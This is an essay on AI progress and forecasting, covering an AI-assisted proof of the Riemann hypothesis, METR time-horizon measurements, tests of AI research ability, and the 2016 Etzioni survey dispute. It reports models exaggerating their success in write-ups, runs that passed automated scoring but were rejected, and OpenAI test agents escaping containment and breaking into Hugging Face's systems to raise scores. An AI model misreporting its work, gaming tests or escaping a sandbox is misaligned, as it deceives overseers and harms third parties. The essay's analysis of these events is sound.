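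Levent Alpöge describes the work in a four-page note, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* on his blog thezvi. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked together in a much simplified case, and he guided the search to a setting where the same trick might apply to the primes. In that setting, a chain of transformations called theta lifts could serve the same purpose as the repeated zeros. Claude suggested using √*X* transformations for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, or a thousand for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that there had been tens of such moments, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

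Alpöge's account of his own part is more reliable than his account of Claude's. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He had taken his description of them from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

On 20 November he released the note and the proof, but no conventional paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In a New York Times story quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand. His complaint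 is about how mathematicians ought to behave, and the proof could be correct even if he is right.

### Checking 17 million lines in a day

The communities that maintain the Lean language's tools and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. A person needs to read only the short statement of the theorem, and a computer can check the rest of the 17 million lines.

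Lean only tests whether the code proves the theorem as written, so the theorem must be stated carefully. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents work on open problems. Some of the agents produced valid proofs of questions unrelated to the intended ones, because of mistakes in translating the problems into Lean. The Riemann hypothesis avoided this risk because the library already contained a definition of it. The communities confirmed that Alpöge had proved the hypothesis exactly as defined there, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

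A proof might also rely on an unproved assumption. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that all 175,187 files of the proof compiled and that its main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Finally, the checker itself might have a bug. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities used several checkers written independently in different programming languages, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The communities also ran the checks on an exported copy, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

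The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, where each number is four more than the last.

Alpöge conceded that much of his code was garbage. Within days, versions of 300,000 lines and then 76,000 lines appeared, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. The latter is more than 200 times shorter than the original, and a group of specialists could realistically read it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also released a draft explaining the proof's methods to colleagues, according to unwire.hk. In early December, however, James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, thought that nobody yet fully understood the proof, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת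 רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

### How widespread the progress is

The proof followed months of other results, which makes it less likely to be a fluke. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), AI systems had already made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own by July 2026. Epoch, a research group that tests AI models, now tracks their progress with a set of unsolved problems called FrontierMath: Open Problems. It used mathematicians' opinions to sort the problems by how significant a solution would be.

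djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months, in a wave of results that came mainly from AI. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Frequent mention is an imperfect measure of importance, but it does rule out the suspicion that AI systems were solving only problems nobody cared about.

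OpenAI published the largest batch on 6 October, with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. They estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI has not disclosed which of the other 3,600 or so problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell whether the failures share a consistent pattern, which would be the best evidence for sceptics.

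### Counterexamples, guidance and clean feedback

In the summer of 2026 a sceptic could reasonably say that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. In May an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomials (Smithsonian, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). Counterexamples suit machines because a program can often generate many candidates and test each by calculation, without a theory of why one should work.

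The objection was out of date by the autumn. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21 per cent. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The Riemann hypothesis concerns infinitely many zeros, so nobody could have proved it by testing cases.

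The objection that a mathematician guided the work is harder to dismiss. Alpöge chose the starting point and the setting, which very few people could have done. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* rightly cautions that the proof doesn't show that the public version of Claude would have found it if simply asked.

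But most of the October results came from a single prompt, with no mathematician guiding the model. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) quotes part of the prompt, in which OpenAI told the model to solve the problem even if it was open. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tested autonomy more strictly. Its organisers ran four AI systems themselves on ten problems from mathematicians' own research, and 30 experts met at Harvard to grade the answers. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* reports that seven of the ten problems received a passing grade.

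AI systems can do research-level mathematics without guidance, though guidance may still matter for the hardest problems. The quasi-Riemann proof was one of the few October results that took more than one prompt.

In all these cases people also chose the problems. After OpenAI's September results on the equations of fluid flow, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that laboratories that used open problems as benchmarks might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). At least one mathematician, Roman Sauer, was more impressed by the techniques. He recognised a favourite trick of his own, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, in the solutions to two October problems that seemed to him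 completely unrelated. He called those solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Applying a method in unfamiliar areas is a large part of mathematical skill, but the results of 2026 hardly test another part, which is deciding which questions are worth asking.

The strongest objection is that mathematics offers unusually clear feedback. A computer can easily check whether a proof is valid, and both the training and the search depend on this. Defector's *What Gets Left Out Of Math's New Era?* argues that what AI can do in any job depends heavily on whether the work has correct answers that are easy to check. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, and a minister may never learn whether a policy did. AI agents have done much worse at open-ended research, where experts have to judge the result. The other Defector article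 adds that physics ultimately relies on experiments. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity, although physicists have also failed at that for decades.

The models depended on automatic checking less than the objection suggests. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for only 42 per cent of the October results, and The Economist's article in the Hindustan Times gave a lower count, 127 of the 372. For the rest, the model had to judge its own arguments much as a mathematician would. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, none of which had a Lean version, and repaired 14 others. Those are small numbers for more than 700 papers, but four days is too short to find every mistake.

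A lot of other work can be checked too, including much of programming and engineering. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, argued after the Riemann proof that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He is right that many experiments in AI research have measurable results. But an experiment that trains a large model may take weeks and cost millions of dollars, while Lean can reject a bad step in seconds. A system that has to learn from such experiments gets far fewer attempts, and the mathematical results don't show how well it would do with so few.

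### Which meanings of "no path" survive

In October 2026 Terence Tao, widely regarded as the best living mathematician, said that the Riemann hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested it might be solved around 2050. Alpöge announced the proof 35 days later. Tao's remark is a modern version of the strongest "no path" claim, that known methods would fall short even if scaled up and extended. The results of 2026 refute that claim for mathematical proof, because the systems that succeeded were neural networks trained on text, improved by reinforcement learning and combined with search.

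The mathematical results of 2026 weaken, but don't refute, the claim that machine learning is far from general intelligence because its methods can't supply some necessary ability. Anyone who still makes that claim has to name the ability. They can no longer cite originality in mathematics, but they can still cite learning on the job over months and good judgement where no test exists.

The results all come from one field, so they do not refute the claim that no existing system is general. They also do not show that anyone in 2017 could have described the route. If anything, they suggest that a route is hard to see even near its end, because forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof in about 2035 just before the announcement.

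The most useful fact for estimating timelines is that AI went from contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis in less than a year, in a field where answers are easy to check. How soon machines could do the rest of people's intellectual work therefore depends a great deal on how much of it is easy to check, or could be made so.

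## Tests of AI on real work and on AI research

Several groups have tried to measure how far AI's success in mathematics extends to paid work. The most widely quoted results come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR describes a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

### How METR measures a time horizon

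METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task comes with clear instructions and a program that can score the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long.

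An AI model then attempts every task six times, with software that lets it use tools, and METR's staff look through suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, they fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, so the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from eight to sixteen. The curve can be written like this, where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

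chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, whatever *b* is. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 2/3, the model should succeed at 80 per cent of tasks that take a person an hour and a half and 20 per cent of tasks that take 96 hours.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

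### From one hour to 27

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. They estimate that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, much faster than the doubling time of about seven months that METR (2026) estimated for 2019 to 2025.

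METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) predicted that within five years agents would do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. On METR's tests, models reached the lower end of that range in twenty months.

A full-time employee works about 167 hours in a month and 2,000 in a year. The horizon has to double 2.6 times to get from 27 hours to 167, and 6.2 times to get to 2,000. The table shows when it would reach each length at different doubling rates, counting from November 2026.

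| Doubling time | Tasks of a working month | Tasks of a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's current estimate) | About 9 months, late summer 2027 | About 22 months, autumn 2028 |
| 4.2 months (from the March 2025 and November 2026 figures alone) | 11 months, autumn 2027 | 26 months, early 2029 |
| 7 months (the pace of 2019 to 2025) | 18 months, mid-2028 | 43 months, mid-2030 |

Even a return to the old pace would delay the year-long tasks by less than two years. So anyone who expects general intelligence to take decades thinks either that the trend will slow far more than this or that it measures the wrong thing.

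### What could make the extrapolation fail

A 50 per cent success rate is too low for most paid work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the measure does not address reliability. According to METR's figures from May 2026, reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the best public models had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent success but only 1.5 hours at 80 per cent. This eightfold difference equals three doublings, which take about 11 months at the current pace. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so requiring 80 per cent success delays the projected dates by about a year.

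Marcus's argument is stronger when the required success rate is higher. If the curve above held up to 99 per cent, a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach that rate only on tasks of up to about 44 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because it would need many more short tasks to measure one accurately.

The tidiness of the tasks matters more. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin lists ways they differ from real jobs that METR acknowledges: a program scores every result, nobody else is involved, and a mistake rarely has lasting consequences. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knows a project would be much quicker. METR also found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

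For the November update, METR added some tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, so it leaves out work of this kind.

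The level of the horizon is also uncertain, because METR has had to keep replacing its tasks with harder ones. When it changed the set in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for one model had a range of 5 to 66 hours. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs that the scoring programs had passed.

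The growth rate is more dependable than the horizons themselves. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's method to a different set of machine learning tasks and got about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly three times METR's figure, but its doubling time of 4.8 months is close to METR's. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. If those people were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. A bias that grew with task length would also distort the doubling time, and METR has too few timings of long tasks to rule that out.

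A shortage of computing power could slow the trend, depending on how much of it comes from growth in computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms make training about six times more efficient each year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models was growing four- or fivefold a year. Combined, these amount to about a 27-fold annual increase, with algorithms accounting for slightly more than half on a logarithmic scale. Their share may have grown since then. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that the year's improvements had come largely without larger training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated in recent years. If computing and algorithms each contributed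 half of the trend, and training runs stopped growing while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would lengthen to about seven months. But a computing shortage would probably slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments that need computing.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses somewhat less tidy tasks than METR's. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, video animation, product design and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. It succeeds if people judge its version at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic published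 a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

This is strong evidence against the idea that AI is improving only where a computer can check the answer, since no program can tell whether an animation is good enough for a client. Scores on the index also seem to be catching up with METR's results. About half the projects had taken the freelancer less than 12 hours. In autumn 2025, when the best horizon was a little over two hours, the curve above would have predicted about 25 per cent success on 12-hour software tasks, ten times the index score then. With a horizon of 27 hours, it predicts about 63 per cent, only one and a half times the score now.

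Freelance projects are still easier to hand over than most jobs, because the client has already specified the work in writing and the work ends when the client receives the file. If an agent fails at nearly 60 per cent of projects, someone also has to check its work to find the failures.

### How agents do inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives success rates on tasks the company's researchers gave to agents. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents did well at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) and badly at writing code for the systems that serve models to users (25 per cent).

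In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from such figures that benchmarks have misled forecasters. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's measure give figures 33 and 41 times higher, and he thinks the gap is growing.

Naam is right that the gap is large. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's four percentages gives a horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. METR's 27 hours is about twelve times the October figure. But the same fit gives a doubling time of about five months, so progress on OpenAI's tasks is slower than on METR's, but not slow. If progress continued at that pace, agents would reach a 27-hour horizon on OpenAI's own work in about a year and a half.

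Four percentages can't support a precise estimate, and the mix of tasks changes as researchers learn what to delegate. They may try harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. They may instead get better at picking tasks that agents can do, which OpenAI warned about, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). People also stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to OpenAI's first report on the subject, *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

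### Research without an answer key

AI research is especially important to test because a system that could do it might speed up the development of its successors. Agents already beat experts at some parts of it, such as making a small language model train faster. In these cases they have a single number to improve and can try hundreds of changes.

Epoch AI ran a harder test in October 2026, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. They could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2 per cent. If the human method had raised a test score from 50 to 70, for example, theirs would have raised it to 53 and 50.4. Both models also exaggerated their success in their write-ups. Two newer models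 did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew of it.

Epoch's test leaves the method open, but its result is a number. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used research questions whose result isn't a number. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for running the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a submission to a leading conference. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Its advantages are that the graders have spent months on the same question and the agent can't look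 up the answer.

The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that kept crashing. This surprised the team, since nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents lacked judgement about the research itself. They started with sensible ideas, similar to those the human researchers began with, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing direction. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and their own reviews still rated their papers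 below the standard for acceptance. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan were also well known for expecting slow progress before they ran the test. But a score of 1 out of 6 is hard to attribute to bias, especially since the AI reviewers found many of the same faults. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could help automate research by using their verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning, much as they use correct answers in mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't yet tell whether AI reviewers are that reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer who rejected everything would have been right both times.

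### The case for fast arrival

People who expect general intelligence soon often argue that AI will speed up AI research, because better models help researchers make the next ones sooner, and those help still more. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which this loop compresses many years of progress into months. The extrapolation above would then be too slow, because each doubling would take less time than the last.

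There are signs that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI already automates a major part of the work by writing and checking code. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent more than two months with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but is very uncertain about that estimate.

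METR also ran a small trial in which researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026).

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from the Anthropic assessment that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors by themselves, less than a year away. METR's own conclusion is more careful. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it isn't confident in the result. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.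 Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs.

The tests with no answer key suggest that the work people still have to do, which includes choosing the question and recognising a dead end, might be a bottleneck in research. If AI made 80 per cent of the work in a project ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would go about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80 per cent took no time at all, the project could go only five times faster. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Infobae reports that, for its November successor, some of them had worked out ideas in conversation with the company's programming assistant, and one credited the assistant with key insights. So the part left to people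 may be starting to shrink too.

### The case for slow arrival

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work to benefit from it. They expect the development and adoption of products that use AI to take decades, however fast researchers invent new methods.

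Their examples come mostly from work where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its signals was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones doctors had already spotted. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to introduce new systems slowly.

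So far this resembles Brooks's argument about slow deployment, but Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption also holds back invention. They argue that much of the knowledge about jobs is unwritten, so developers can acquire it only by putting systems to work and seeing what goes wrong. Society will not let them make thousands of mistakes in medicine or law to collect that experience.

The jump in the Remote Labor Index counts against this part of the argument. Within about a year, general-purpose models became much better at many different trades, without any developer spending decades in each one. But freelance work comes with its context written down. The argument still has force for jobs such as running a hospital ward, where the knowledge is local and experiments can hurt people.

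### How the same trend gives different dates

Two people can accept METR's 27 hours and its current doubling time and still reach very different forecasts. Suppose one of them thinks that a horizon of a working month on tidy tasks is enough for AI to take over most intellectual work, and that each doubling will take 10 per cent less time than the one before. This person would expect AI to reach that horizon in about nine months.

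The other person wants a machine that can handle a project as long as a whole career, about 80,000 hours, which takes 11.5 doublings. They also think real work is a hundred times harder than METR's tasks of the same length, which adds 6.6 doublings, and that each doubling will take 10 per cent longer than the last as easy improvements run out. These assumptions give about 14 years. If the person also wants the machines to be in general use, and expects adoption to take as long as Narayanan and Kapoor do, they will give a date decades away.

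Both sets of assumptions can be tested. Data like OpenAI's can show how much harder real work is, and a few more years of measurements will show whether the doubling times are getting shorter or longer. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and stronger models. If the original researchers accepted an AI's paper on their own research question, the longer estimate would be much harder to defend.

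## The 2016 dispute between Oren Etzioni and Stuart Russell over what experts believe

You cannot infer whether someone fears powerful AI from when they expect it to arrive. But in 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, asked leading researchers when superintelligence would arrive and presented their answers as evidence that they saw no threat.

### A survey with one question

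In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional body, sent Etzioni's survey to 193 of its fellows, people it has honoured for long and important contributions. Eighty (41 per cent) replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the only question, which gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in nearly every field) and asked when "we will achieve" it.

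| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so 92.5 per cent of the answers seemed to support him. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* repeated this message, summing up the experts' opinion as "Not much". It also quoted a fellow who thought superintelligence would most likely take centuries, similar to the "hundreds of years" that Calo attributed to the mainstream a year later.

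The fellows were well qualified to judge the state of the field. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) names the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Edward Feigenbaum and Rodney Brooks among those who replied. The fellows have also been right so far. None of them expected superintelligence by March 2026, and nobody had built it by that September, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. But the same article reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects superintelligence in one to ten years, which falls in the period that only six fellows chose.

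### The reply

Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that Etzioni had not asked anyone about danger, and revealed that Russell had taken the survey himself and answered "more than 25 years". By Etzioni's reasoning, Russell was therefore unconcerned, although he was one of the best-known people in the field worried about the risk. The same reasoning would apply to Bostrom, who had written that the typical dates in his own surveys of experts gave too little weight to late arrival.

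Hinton was probably in the same position. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports that he told Bostrom he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" but had no hope that it would be a force for good, because governments would use it to terrorise people. He also doubted that people could control something more intelligent than themselves. Feigenbaum told the magazine that AI was "eons away" and that it was ridiculous to discuss such things so early. If both men answered the survey as they had spoken, neither expected superintelligence within 25 years, and their answers would not have shown which of them was worried.

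Dafoe and Russell also argued that Etzioni had missed the point of Bostrom's book, which explicitly does not claim that a breakthrough is near. Bostrom worried that learning to control a superintelligent machine might take longer than building one. If he is right, people should start working on control early, even if the machine is a long way off. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had also warned about intelligent machines without calling them imminent.

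Dafoe and Russell wrote that the same results could have carried the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That overstates the results in the other direction, since expecting something to happen is weaker than thinking that nothing could prevent it. But most of the fellows expected superintelligence eventually, which is hard to reconcile with Calo's "simply no path" if that means there can never be one.

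Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who called Bostrom the Donald Trump of AI, and said Bostrom had accepted an apology by email. He welcomed what he saw as agreement that claims about risk should rest on data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" about the remaining disagreements, and did not explain how a question about dates could measure concern.

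One of the critics, Dafoe, was not quite neutral, because he was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom ran at Oxford. FHI stated this affiliation when it announced the reply. The affiliation is a reason to check the reply's figures, but anyone can read Etzioni's question and confirm that it did not mention danger.

### What the most-cited researchers said about danger

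*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that did ask about the consequences for humanity. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Later and larger surveys use the same term for a much stricter standard. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point, and then divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

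| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of such machines | Average chance of "on balance bad" | Average chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |

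The most-cited authors expected a good outcome overall, giving the two good options a combined probability of 60 per cent. But Dafoe and Russell calculated that more than half of this group put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15 per cent or higher. That contradicts Etzioni's headline, though the evidence is weak, because more than half of 29 people could be as few as 15, and "on balance bad" includes outcomes far short of extinction.

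People who thought the subject was nonsense may also have been less likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered, but only three then replied, too few to show whether the majority who had not responded thought differently.

The table contains a better argument against Etzioni than the 15 per cent figure. Three of the groups expected the machines at almost the same time, but one thought catastrophe two or three times as likely as the other two did. So the date people give is a poor guide to how worried they are.

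Attendees of the philosophy conference, most of whom did no technical work, were more worried than the most-cited authors, which gives Calo some support. But the most worried group came from the AGI conferences, where the great majority did technical work. They had chosen an unusual specialty, and some had attended a meeting about the risks, so they don't represent the field either.

The two surveys give consistent dates, as far as anyone can compare them. If the most-cited authors gave only an even chance of typical human ability by 2050, most of them would have put superintelligence more than 25 years after 2016.

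### When distance is a reason not to worry

Etzioni's view was milder than his headline. He told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that it was reasonable to think about dangerous AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years, but that it was not urgent. He could be right about the urgency, depending on how long the precautions take.

Suppose a dangerous machine will arrive in 40 years and the precautions take ten. People who know the date can wait 30 years before they start. If they know only that it will arrive between 15 and 80 years from now, they can safely wait only five, unless they can count on a clear warning at least ten years ahead. So waiting is safe only if a reliable date or warning leaves enough time to prepare.

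The predicted dates were not reliable. In early 2017 Walsh surveyed 200 AI researchers about when machines would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition. The median researcher gave an even chance by 2061 but a 10 per cent chance by 2035, 18 years away. Predictions about particular abilities have also been badly wrong. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of an image would take at least 20 more years of basic research. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top".

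Etzioni's evidence that machines were far from general intelligence came from a prize competition to pass a New York science exam for 13-year-olds. Thousands of teams entered, and none scored above 60 per cent on the multiple-choice part. In 2019 his institute's program Aristo scored over 90 per cent on questions of that kind.

In a 2020 article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints with objections, Etzioni listed developments that would count as a warning. He called them canaries, after the birds that warned miners of gas. They included human-level driving, AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and a voice assistant capable of a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Once a canary "collapsed", he wrote, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. The critic objected that Etzioni also treated the canaries as signs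 that human-level AI was close, and that this safety work might take many years.

At least one canary has collapsed, since chatbots have held such conversations since late 2022. It is doubtful that the time since then has been ample. Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate* reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get information that would raise their test scores. In *Etzioni on AI*, Etzioni (2026) describes debating with the physicist Max Tegmark whether this was rogue AI or human error. Either way, a leading developer had failed to contain systems well short of superintelligence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress to gain time.

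Better lists of warning signs might help, and in *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose asking experts to map the milestones and how they depend on one another. But people also have to accept a warning when it comes. Poggio, for example, dismissed Google's captions as automatic associations made without understanding.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

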